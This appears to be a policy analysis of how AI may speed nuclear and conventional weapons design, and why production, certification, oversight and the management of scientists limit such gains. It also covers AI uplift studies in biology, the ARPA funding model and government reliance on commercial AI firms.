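| Partial tests | Scientists test parts and materials without a nuclear explosion | Scheduling experiments, adjusting them as they run, analysing data |
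| Certification | Laboratory directors vouch for the design's safety and performance | Gathering the evidence and finding gaps in it |
| Production | Factories make, inspect and assemble the parts | Checking parts, planning work, drafting safety documents |
| Deployment | The armed forces take delivery and the laboratories watch for ageing | Predicting how old parts will behave |

The W93, a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles, shows roughly how long the later stages take. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*, detailed development was to start in October 2026 and production in the mid-2030s. In 2024, NNSA estimated the cost at $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion. The laboratories compare the main options before detailed development begins, so a tool that only produced early ideas faster would not get the W93 into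 production much sooner.

### What AI does in the nuclear laboratories

American weapons scientists have relied heavily on computer simulation since explosive tests stopped, and AI extends that work. "AI is just another way of doing computers," said Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. He added that nobody is proposing to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

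Seven of the 26 challenges that the Department of Energy set for Genesis concern nuclear security:

- assessing nuclear threats and responding to emergencies
- turning old nuclear records into data that AI can use
- getting more experiments out of the existing test facilities
- linking weapons designers with the factories
- detecting attempts to spread nuclear weapons
- speeding up production planning and safety reviews
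- tracing nuclear material to its source

The challenges on emergencies, the spread of weapons and the tracing of material are meant to protect people from nuclear threats. The other four, and an eighth listed elsewhere on materials for "strategic deterrence", would help the laboratories and factories that look after America's own weapons.

Emulators are useful when designers want to compare many variations. If a full simulation took a day, designers could test 365 variations a year on one computer. With an emulator that took a second, they could test 86,400 in a day. The department wants emulators of factory processes as well as of weapons physics, so that designers can see early whether a part would be hard to make.

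The archive project would give those models more to learn from. Much of the record of eight decades of nuclear research exists only as notes, printed reports and photographs. The department wants AI to read them, reconstruct shapes from old drawings and link each design to its test results in a form that simulations can use. It expects this to cut cataloguing labour to about a tenth. Since nobody is adding results from new explosive tests, and most of the people who ran the old ones have retired, this may be one of the programme's more valuable uses of AI.

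In the experimental facilities, AI would plan and schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and combine the measurements with simulations. The department hopes to learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. But the facilities can also be a bottleneck, because experiments cannot begin until a laboratory is built. An underground laboratory for plutonium experiments in Nevada is still under construction. Its budget has grown from $560 million to $830 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Project Management Project Dashboard* (2026).

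The challenges describe what the department wants, but fewer results have been published. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a camera system that uses machine learning to measure 3D-printed parts layer by layer. Engineers demonstrated it on a production-scale part too large for an ordinary CT scan. Researchers there have also built AI agents that set up, run and troubleshoot programs on supercomputers, with people checking the work. These tools save time on inspection and computing, but they are not evidence that AI can design a better warhead.

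NNSA wants AI to shorten the design schedule. In a request to industry in December 2025, NNSA (2025) listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its aims. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI weapons designers already use, because much of the work is secret. The 13 Genesis projects that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead cover subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, infers that most of the laboratory's AI work relates to weapons, because weapons account for about 89 per cent of its requested budget. That is a reasonable guess, but the laboratory may not divide its AI work in the same proportions as its budget. More convincingly, the group says that civilian projects can strengthen the staff, computers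 and models that weapons work also uses.

### Certifying a warhead without exploding it

The United States has kept to its moratorium on explosive nuclear tests because successive governments have judged that they can keep the arsenal safe and reliable without them. Testing again would also give Russia and China a reason to resume their own tests. Both have carried out fewer tests than the United States, which conducted more than 1,000, so they might learn more from new ones.

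Scientists therefore have to judge a warhead by its margin and its uncertainty. The margin is how far they expect its performance to exceed the minimum it needs, and the uncertainty is how far wrong that estimate could be. Suppose simulations give a familiar design a margin of 30 units, with an uncertainty of 10. The scientists can be confident in it, because even a large error would leave it above the minimum. A very different design with a margin of 45 and an uncertainty of 60 would look better in simulations, but nobody could responsibly certify it, because its actual performance could fall below the minimum.

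Records of past explosions reduce the uncertainty for designs that resemble the ones tested. Partial tests can reduce it further. Some replace plutonium with other materials, some use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and others use lasers to recreate extreme temperatures and pressures. Each covers part of the physics, and scientists rely on simulations to combine the results.

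AI makes it easier to search for unfamiliar designs, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty about them. An emulator reproduces the errors of the simulations it was trained on and adds some of its own. A search through a million designs will also tend to select those whose performance the emulator overestimates. Designers can limit the effect of these errors by staying close to tested designs, rejecting candidates with large uncertainties and repeating the full simulation, but these precautions also keep them away from the most novel designs. AI is therefore better suited to improving an existing type of warhead than to inventing a new class of weapon.

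The physicists Asplund and von Hippel (2023) warned in *Dealing with a debacle* that future warheads may depart from designs that the laboratories have tested, and that this could bring demands to resume explosive testing. Their argument also applies to AI, although they were not writing about it. If AI gave a laboratory many promising designs that it could not certify, the laboratory would have a new reason to ask for tests.

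The government has already raised the possibility of testing for other reasons. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis" with other nuclear powers. In a February 2026 memo, David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programmes, told staff to carry out the order but left the next steps undecided, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026).

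### Fast design and slow factories

NNSA asked Congress for $499 million in fiscal year 2027 for a new "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme to design, prototype and demonstrate weapons, up from $305 million for the offices the programme replaces. It also asked for $4.9 billion, almost ten times as much, for making pits and for related facilities, as Liang reported in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (2026). The $499 million covers design by any method, and it is unknown how much of it would pay for AI.

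A separate $100 million budget line suggests three new weapons. One would be dropped from aircraft and is probably a modern bomb for attacking buried targets. The second may be a warhead for a new re-entry vehicle (the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere), and the third may be for use at sea.

Beck's memo set a target for NNSA to demonstrate at least two new weapons from its rapid programme and move them into the stockpile by the end of 2028. By then, Los Alamos should also be making 60 pits a year, about ten times its average rate between 2007 and 2011, when it made 31 in total.

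The main pit factory, which NNSA is building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, will open much later. It is meant to make 50 pits a year, alongside 30 at Los Alamos. In February 2026 GAO put completion at September 2035 and the cost at over $22 billion. In October, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported a newer figure of $23.5 billion for the main building. The baseline is NNSA's formal commitment to Congress on cost and schedule.

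| Facility | Earlier cost | Newer cost | Delay or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River pit plant | Over $22 billion | $23.5 billion for the main building | September 2035 |
| Main uranium building, Tennessee | $4.73 billion | $7.45 billion | About six years late |
| Lithium plant, Tennessee | $0.87–1.5 billion | $6 billion | About six years late |

The whole uranium project, which includes other buildings, will cost $10.35 billion. NNSA expects it to reach full operation in 2034, eight years late, according to GAO. Until then, workers will keep processing uranium in a 1945 building that predates modern safety codes.

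Delays have spread well beyond these plants. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that the combined overrun on NNSA's large construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, while the combined delay rose from 9 years to 30. Two uranium buildings account for about 80 per cent of the extra cost, so the totals exaggerate how badly a typical project has gone. But seven other projects had exceeded their original budgets by more than 20 per cent, or were expected to.

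The causes were mostly weak management by contractors, poor work by suppliers, and the rising cost of equipment and materials. Faster warhead design would not fix any of them. AI might help with factory design, which has been a problem at Savannah River. NNSA allowed the project to set its cost and schedule with 60 per cent of the design complete instead of the usual 90, according to a GAO passage quoted by SRS Watch (2026), a group that monitors the site. Costs could therefore rise again as engineers finish the design.

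In September NNSA (2026) announced that its Tennessee plant had finished a major set of parts for the B61-13 bomb seven months early. The B61-13 is a variant of a bomb already in the arsenal, and factories had recently made the closely related B61-12. The familiar design and working production line probably did more than AI to speed up the work. The two weapons that Beck wants by 2028 would be most likely to meet that date if they also adapted existing designs, but then they would be weak evidence that AI had made new kinds of warhead possible.

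### Designs that are easier to make

Officials reply that AI can also help with production. At present the laboratories hand a design to the factories, which send it back if they find they cannot make it reliably. The Department of Energy wants designers and factories to work from a shared computer model, so that they can find such problems before anyone makes a part. It promises new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost", but does not say how much time or money it expects to save.

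AI could raise a factory's output by finding designs that need fewer manufacturing steps. If a part goes through 20 steps, each of which succeeds 98 per cent of the time, only about 67 per cent of the parts will be usable. With a design that needed ten such steps, about 82 per cent would be usable, and the factory would produce over a fifth more good parts from the same number of attempts.

AI could also shorten paperwork. Workers who handle dangerous materials need detailed plans and safety analyses, and the department aims to cut the time for planning and documentation by more than half. If these took 30 per cent of the time on a job, halving them would make the job about 1.18 times as fast. That would be useful, but the work would still need a factory. A new manufacturing process must also be tested physically. According to GAO, for the most expensive projects the department requires a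 critical technology to reach level 7 of 9 on its readiness scale, a working prototype in realistic conditions, before officials approve the final budget.

The greatest saving might come from designing around existing parts. *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing* (Spaulding, 2025) reports that the United States has more than 15,000 pits in storage from dismantled weapons. More than 5,000 share a single design that full-scale tests have shown to be reusable. NNSA expects up to half of the W93 warheads to contain reused pits. AI could help test the agency's claim that it is reaching the limit of what it can reuse. Reusing pits is the quickest way past the bottleneck, but it restricts designers to configurations close to the old ones.

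### How urgently the old pits need replacing

The arsenal needs new plutonium pits only if the old ones are wearing out or if the government wants new warheads that cannot use them. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium. Congress asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to assess the problem.

The result, which came out in August 2026, was that the pits are "aging slowly" and that the changes scientists have seen "do not call into question present weapons performance" (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). The NNSA at first refused to release even the unclassified summary and is still withholding the full study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) treats the finding as proof that the new pits are for new warheads, not for maintaining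 old ones.

JASON's own conclusion, in *Plutonium Aging* (2026), was more cautious. The report notes that some effects of ageing have appeared since 2010 and that scientists should have updated assessments of each weapon by 2030. It also recommends that NNSA establish the ability to make pits, in case it needs them later. It warns that analyses of old data collected for other purposes are risky, and calls for rigorous outside review before officials rely on them. An AI model trained on the digitised archives would need the same review.

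In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. The pits in today's weapons are about 37 to 48 years old, according to Spaulding and Asplund, and the arsenal has roughly 3,700 weapons. At 80 pits a year, replacing every pit would take 46 years. By this rough calculation, if NNSA replaced the oldest pits first, it could start as late as about 2043 and still replace each one before it was 100 years old.

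That is eight years after the planned completion of the Savannah River plant. Eight years would be a comfortable margin for most projects, but NNSA's uranium plant is already that late. The finding therefore weakens the case for building a factory quickly more than the case for building one at all. Whether the country should have new warheads is a separate question that depends on what the government thinks will deter its rivals.

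### Safety and oversight

NNSA's hurry worries people who live near its sites. The Department of Energy describes safety rules in its dangerous facilities as slow, fragmented and incompatible with the urgency of its mission. It wants AI to read the rules, carry out safety analyses and write work plans, with records that people can check. Tri-Valley CAREs fears that a model could miss a hazard, use an outdated record or overstate the certainty of its findings. A mistake could affect which protective equipment workers use or whether a dangerous job goes ahead.

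Poor safety can also cause delay. In 2011 workers at Los Alamos placed plutonium rods dangerously close together for a photograph. Spaulding and Asplund note that the plutonium facility then shut down for several years. An AI tool that saved weeks on each safety review would not be worth using if it made another shutdown of that length more likely.

Used carefully, software that checks every work plan against every rule might catch errors that tired people miss. NNSA could test this by giving a model old safety cases with known mistakes and comparing its performance with that of experienced reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a February meeting on nuclear risk saw a need for more testing. They considered AI in weapons research less risky than AI that advises leaders in a crisis, but found that tests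 and rules were lagging behind the uses of AI.

Outside oversight may be weakening as the work speeds up. In March 2025 the Energy Secretary ordered that projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion need independent reviews only at certain decision points. Energy Department officials also ordered an internal review of the pit programme that year, and the group Nukewatch New Mexico has sued to obtain the report. AI could make outside checks harder still if important decisions depended on secret data and private companies' software.

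### Missiles and drones

Conventional weapons avoid the hardest of these problems. A team can fly a drone, crash it, change the design and fly another a week later. At that pace, 20 rounds of testing take under five months, compared with 20 years at one round a year. The flights also provide data for correcting an AI model. In Ukraine, where a small attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars, makers have changed designs within weeks to cope with Russian jamming.

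This makes conventional weapons the more promising use of AI in design, but good public evidence is scarce. News reports often concern AI that steers a weapon or recognises a target, rather than AI that designs one. For example, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft from the American company Anduril, first flew in October 2025. The company said this was 556 days after it began with a clean-sheet design. The flight is well established, but the starting point is less clear because the aircraft descends from one that another firm was developing before Anduril bought that firm in 2023. The aircraft's considerable autonomy in flight does not show that AI shortened the design work.

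Divergent, a company in California, comes closer to AI-assisted design. Its software generates the shape of a structure to meet given loads and weight limits, and 3D printers make it. Defence contractors have used the system for drone and missile structures. Such parts can be made and flown, but AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of printing, which saves time on tooling and assembly whether a person or software designs the part. The two are also hard to separate in NNSA's Aires Tide test vehicle.

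In 2019 Yan Xinghui and colleagues at Tsinghua University in China published a machine-learning method for improving the shape of a missile's control fins with fewer airflow simulations. The paper is good evidence that the method works in simulation, but not that China has built a missile with it.

More recent Chinese claims are about language models. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Wang Yongqing, a chief designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, had said his team was using technology from the AI company DeepSeek to help develop new fighter aircraft. He said it relieved researchers of tedious tasks. This is believable, and similar to how other scientists use AI, but we can't tell from his remark how much time the tool saved. The same year, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios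 in 48 seconds. Such a system would help plan battles rather than design weapons, and its speed doesn't show whether its assessments were right.

The strongest evidence would be a comparison between similar missiles or drones designed with and without AI, measured from the first requirement to a successful flight. Militaries could make such comparisons far more cheaply than NNSA could for warheads, but they may not publish the results because rivals would also be interested in them.

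Production can be the bottleneck for conventional weapons too. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the US government to raise its yearly output of PAC-3 MSE missile interceptors from about 600 to 2,000. The design was already in service, but the company expected the increase to take seven years.

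## How institutions help or ruin a programme

Poor management by contractors caused much of the delay at NNSA's new plants. Poor management has done even more damage in countries that tried to build weapons in secret. Researchers have compared those programmes, and their main finding is that money and a leader's determination do not predict success well, while the way leaders treat their scientists makes a large difference. None of these programmes used modern AI, but AI will not help a government much if its scientists are afraid to report what failed.

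### Money, ambition and the bomb

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans tried to explain why countries became worse at building nuclear weapons as the technology grew older. He counted 17 dedicated projects, in which the country's top leaders had clearly decided to build a bomb.

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
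| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons after 1970. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia, Brazil and South Korea tried and failed, and Iran's project was unresolved when Hymans wrote. If technology had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster, because much of the science was public by then and some of the equipment was for sale on the black market.

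The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the starting date didn't matter, there would be about a 1 in 95 chance that all six failures fell among the nine later projects with a known result. The average of 17 years is less reliable, because it comes from three cases and South Africa was much faster than the other two.

Money does not explain why some nuclear programmes succeeded and others failed. Hymans pointed out in the 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the countries that built the bomb were poorer on average, when they started, than the countries that failed. Iraq spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, although George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, once said that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power.

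The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more serious rival explanation, since it came into force in 1970, exactly when the slowdown began. Hymans replies that its inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not notice Iraq's large project until the 1991 Gulf War, and by then the slowdown was already obvious.

His own explanation is management. Projects do well when leaders give scientists enough resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this in states with strong rules and a professional civil service. Where power is personal, officials expect the ruler to interfere, and a ruler who badly wants the bomb will interfere more, which can slow the project down. Reviewing the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs (2013) agreed that organisation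 and management probably determine whether a state gets the bomb.

### Iraq, Libya and the cases that do not fit

In Hymans's account, Iraqi scientists were keen to build a weapon after Israel bombed their country's unfinished reactor in 1981, but years of distrust and bullying wore them down. This treatment was worst after 1987, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control.

Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), doubted that Saddam's interference caused Iraq's nuclear programme to fail. Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani put more of the blame on the chief scientist, who kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on his own technical choice over a proven one. Iraq was also short of engineers and industry. It is also hard to blame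 personal rule when the same regime managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, also a political scientist, gives a different account in *Unclear Physics* (2016). In a talk summarised by the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2017), she argued that neither Saddam nor Libya's Muammar Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority, and that both had weakened the state institutions such a project needs. In Libya almost every initiative stalled because there was nobody to carry it out, while the authorities believed they were five years from a bomb. According to Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016), she concluded that weak institutions left both leaders unable to monitor progress.

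Hymans describes scientists who suffer from too much attention from their leaders, while Braut-Hegghammer describes leaders who cannot see what their scientists are doing. One programme can have both problems, because people will not tell the truth to a ruler who frightens them. Lynn Eden notes in her introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) that fearful scientists and officials in both countries gave their leaders unrealistic timetables.

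The two scholars disagree about how close Iraq came. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks Saddam had already given up on his nuclear scientists, and cites the regime's order that they stay in their facilities as human shields when the American bombing began. The order suggests that Saddam placed little value on the scientists, but it does not show that they would have failed if he had left them to work for another ten years.

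The Soviet Union is the hardest case for Hymans's theory to explain. Stalin's rule was as personal as any, yet his project was the second most efficient in history. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, added that the United States, which was fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index Hymans used for the quality of government. Hymans replied that the index is crude, that "institutions are not destiny", and that what matters most is whether scientists get autonomy, which a dictator can grant.

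That reply preserves his claim about management, but it makes the type of state less useful for prediction. Outsiders can easily see that one man rules a country, but they would have to know much more to judge how he treats a particular laboratory. Hymans judged this from detailed histories, and he admits that others would find his method hard to repeat. The reasoning may also be circular, because a historian who knows a project succeeded may be inclined to describe its managers as wise.

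### Skills that nobody wrote down

Autonomy matters partly because much of what a research team knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied former state biological weapons programmes, mainly American and Soviet, and found that gathering information and experts was not enough for success. How managers organised the work could also help a programme or hold it back.

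In the 2014 book that grew out of the article, she explains that laboratories usually learn a method from a visitor who can demonstrate it. They then adapt it to their own conditions and rarely record the changes. The knowledge therefore belongs to a working team, and managers can destroy it by splitting the team up. The American programme was repeatedly reorganised and had no unified management. After almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces, according to a review in Eden and colleagues.

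Secrecy makes this worse by limiting who may talk to whom. Leaders of covert programmes also tend to choose people for loyalty instead of skill. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and political interference led staff to focus on following procedure and sometimes to fake results.

Hymans praised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in a review but found two gaps. She never defines what would count as success, so it is hard to say how strong the barriers are. She also describes Soviet and Iraqi management as similar, although the Soviet programme got much further. Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation, which she counts as weaknesses, may have helped scientists hide from Moscow.

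NNSA has also lost skills that it later needed. In the 2000s it needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish a submarine warhead. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. New batches failed until scientists discovered that the material needed an impurity, which the old process had supplied without anyone realising it mattered. The plan to have AI read the nuclear archives will recover much forgotten work, but not details that nobody knew to record.

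### Whether AI weakens the barrier

An AI assistant might replace some of this experience by answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks on biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the others finished the core tasks, which is no real difference.

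The AI group did tend to get further before stopping. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Members of both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which would make sense if people learn manual skills by watching others.

The result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that security experts rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people from misusing biology.

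There is also reason to expect the barrier to fall slowly. Everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that existing AI tests may miss these problems because they use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. A model could score well on such tests and still give poor advice about a failed experiment.

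A trial with novices is only indirect evidence about a state programme, because governments can hire trained people. Their usual problem is getting those people to work together. AI could help new staff learn faster and help specialists understand one another's fields. It could also record what technicians do, including small changes that nobody would otherwise have written down. It would help much less with a manager who punishes bad news. In a secret laboratory, the rules that stop colleagues from sharing data may also stop them from giving it to a commercial model.

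### What a patron does to research

The Russian and Iraqi cases both involve a powerful patron whose favour the programme depends on. A patron can distort research without anyone committing fraud. If officials fund research that fits his beliefs in order to please him, scientists with a different theory get less money and produce fewer results, which makes their theory look weaker than it is.

Next, managers stop reporting bad news to their superiors. Suppose news of a serious failure has to pass through four managers, each of whom passes it on 70 per cent of the time. The leader will hear of it only 24 per cent of the time. If he thought there was an even chance that the programme was in trouble, hearing nothing should lower his estimate only to 43 per cent. If each manager passed on bad news 95 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower it to 16 per cent. A leader whose managers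 are frightened therefore learns little from hearing no bad news, and he may not realise it.

Finally, the critics leave or lose their jobs. In Iraq's biological programme, the regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Once the critics have gone, the patron hears only from people who agree with him, or say they do, and he allocates the next round of money on their advice.

Oleksandr Bogomolets was a patron's favourite of this kind, whose claims about living to 150 pleased Stalin. He believed that ageing depended on the condition of the body's connective tissue, and he developed a serum to heal wounds and slow ageing. According to *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026), the government backed production of the serum, and he received a Stalin Prize in 1941 and the title Hero of Labour in 1944. His work on longevity dated from about 1930, so nobody could have followed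 patients long enough before he received these honours to learn whether the serum lengthened their lives.

Bogomolets died in 1946, and four years later the Soviet authorities declared his doctrine unscientific. The verdict on the serum may have been as political as the prize, since Stalin was still in power and the state had suppressed genetics in 1948 in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. When a ruler's favour settles scientific questions, even a correct decision is weak evidence that anyone looked at the data.

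Russia's present longevity project shows some of the same signs. It has produced little peer-reviewed research in major international journals, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Alexander Ostrovskiy, who pioneered bioprinting in Russia, said that the scientists "are probably telling Putin what he wants to hear to secure funding". He left the country after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and sold his company, which now works with the government. Ostrovskiy is guessing about what people tell Putin, and sanctions might partly explain why there are so few papers. Still, a scientist who voiced doubts about the plan would be contradicting Kovalchuk, who is well connected.

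### Patrons who protected good work

Some patrons have protected research from politics. General Nie Rongzhen, who led China's nuclear weapons project, put expertise ahead of political loyalty, which was unusual under Mao. "As a manager, I am a servant," he liked to say. China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule.

Those three years may have been decisive, because in 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party and among educated people, and many scientists lost their posts. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, China would have had no bomb by then and probably none for another decade. The nuclear submarine project, still unfinished, lost its leading scientists to farm work. Kampani objects that the submarine's missile took nearly two more decades after Mao died, so politics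 cannot explain the whole delay.

Stalin protected Soviet physicists too. According to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), officials planned a conference in 1949 to condemn quantum mechanics and relativity as ideologically unsound, but cancelled it, apparently because physicists warned that it would harm the bomb project. Stalin reportedly said to leave the physicists in peace, since "we can always shoot them later".

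Stalin protected physics and wrecked biology in the same years. One likely reason is that he could check the physicists' work, since he would know within a few years whether their bomb exploded. A serum against ageing can't be tested that clearly within a ruler's lifetime, so a patron can go on believing in it for as long as he likes. By this reasoning, patronage is more dangerous in a longevity programme than in a missile programme. Nuclear warhead programmes fall somewhere in between, now that countries have mostly stopped test explosions.

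### Ways to catch failure early

Kampani argued in McAllister and colleagues that leaders are generalists who can inspire or bribe their experts but cannot judge them, so they need institutions to do it. Secret programmes usually operate outside those institutions.

A programme can improve its chances by having rival teams work on the same problem by different routes, as the Manhattan Project did. If two routes each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is 51 per cent, and a third such route raises it to 66 per cent. The gain is smaller if all the teams share a mistaken assumption. Rivals also have a reason to point out flaws in one another's work, so the leader can learn of problems that a team is afraid to report itself. However, running several teams costs more, and somebody eventually has to tell the losing team to stop.

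Milestones make it easier to end a failing project. A team agrees in advance what it will show by a certain date, and loses its funding if it cannot. Milestones work badly when the team sets them itself, because it will choose ones it expects to meet, and they can discourage people from trying anything difficult. They are impossible to enforce when the goal is vague. A manager in the Genesis Mission would find it hard to cancel a project for failing to achieve a "significant" reduction in radioactive waste.

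Outside review is another safeguard, provided that the programme cannot suppress the result. NNSA at first withheld even the summary of JASON's plutonium study, but it did not control Congress, which had ordered the study and would read it. Russia's parliament is unlikely to ask for a similar review of Putin's longevity project.

A government can let scientists choose their methods while outsiders decide whether the results justify more money. This is consistent with Hymans's advice to leave scientists alone, which is mostly about how they do their work.

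### What studies of the ARPA model found

The ARPA model is the best-known attempt to combine freedom with a willingness to cancel. It is named after the American defence research agency founded in 1958 and now called DARPA, and the United States has since copied it for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H). The agencies hire programme managers from universities and companies for a few years at a time. Each manager designs a programme, picks the projects, meets the teams often and can cut their funding. Because managers soon leave, they have less reason to protect their careers by defending a failing project.

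The handful of famous successes behind DARPA's reputation, above all the computer network that led to the internet, are weak evidence for its model, because an agency that funded thousands of projects for over 60 years would probably have had some great successes under any system. Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, found little systematic evidence on how well the model works, but argued that it suits young technologies with plenty of room to improve and a clear public mission. If so, it should suit the search for better measures of ageing, which ARPA-H is paying for, but not the construction of a plutonium factory.

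ARPA-E has provided the best data, because the agency let researchers study its internal records. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers often overruled outside reviewers' rankings. The managers tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one was enthusiastic, and these projects did not do noticeably worse. In a second study, *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney found that managers often changed a project's budget or length after it had started. The managers therefore used their freedom, but this does not show that another kind of agency would have achieved less.

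A fairer test compares winners with similar applicants who lost. Goldstein and colleagues did this in *Nature Energy* in 2020 for start-ups that applied to ARPA-E in its early days. The winners later obtained patents at about twice the rate of comparable companies, but they were no more successful at raising private money or finding a buyer. Although the sample was small and patents are an imperfect measure of invention, the result suggests that the ARPA model helps start-ups more with invention than with commercial success.

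DARPA has an advantage because the armed forces can buy what it develops, and a state weapons programme also has a ready buyer. Nobody has promised to buy a drug for ageing, and American regulators do not yet have a way to approve one.

### When a company owns the model

In the nuclear programmes that Hymans studied, the state usually owned the main facilities and employed the scientists, whereas private companies own the strongest AI models. The Department of Energy can train specialised models on its own data, but for general-purpose ones it depends on firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all partners in Genesis.

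A government that rents a model can lose access if the company raises its price, changes its terms or goes out of business. Companies also update their models, and if engineers used one version to check a safety analysis and the company then withdrew it, nobody could repeat the check. Holding a copy on government computers avoids this. In 2025 OpenAI installed models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that serves the three nuclear weapons laboratories. But those copies will fall behind as OpenAI improves its models, and the laboratory needs OpenAI's permission to replace them.

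Companies may also object to what a government does with their models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court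 to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer can influence its own models. If the government takes that reasoning seriously, it will want copies of models that it can run and inspect without the developer's help. Companies that ask for limits on military use may lose government business. A dispute about weapons or surveillance could also deprive a research programme of a tool that its scientists use for unrelated work. The easiest protection is to build software that works with several companies' models.

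### A state-run AI project

The government could instead develop the most advanced AI itself. That would be a far larger undertaking than Genesis, which mostly applies AI to other problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Even $200 billion would be 40 times what the White House has announced for Genesis.

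Security is one of the main arguments for such a project. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. A government could concentrate the work in a few well-guarded places. Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a single national project could also impose safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under a national project and high if private companies continue with little regulation.

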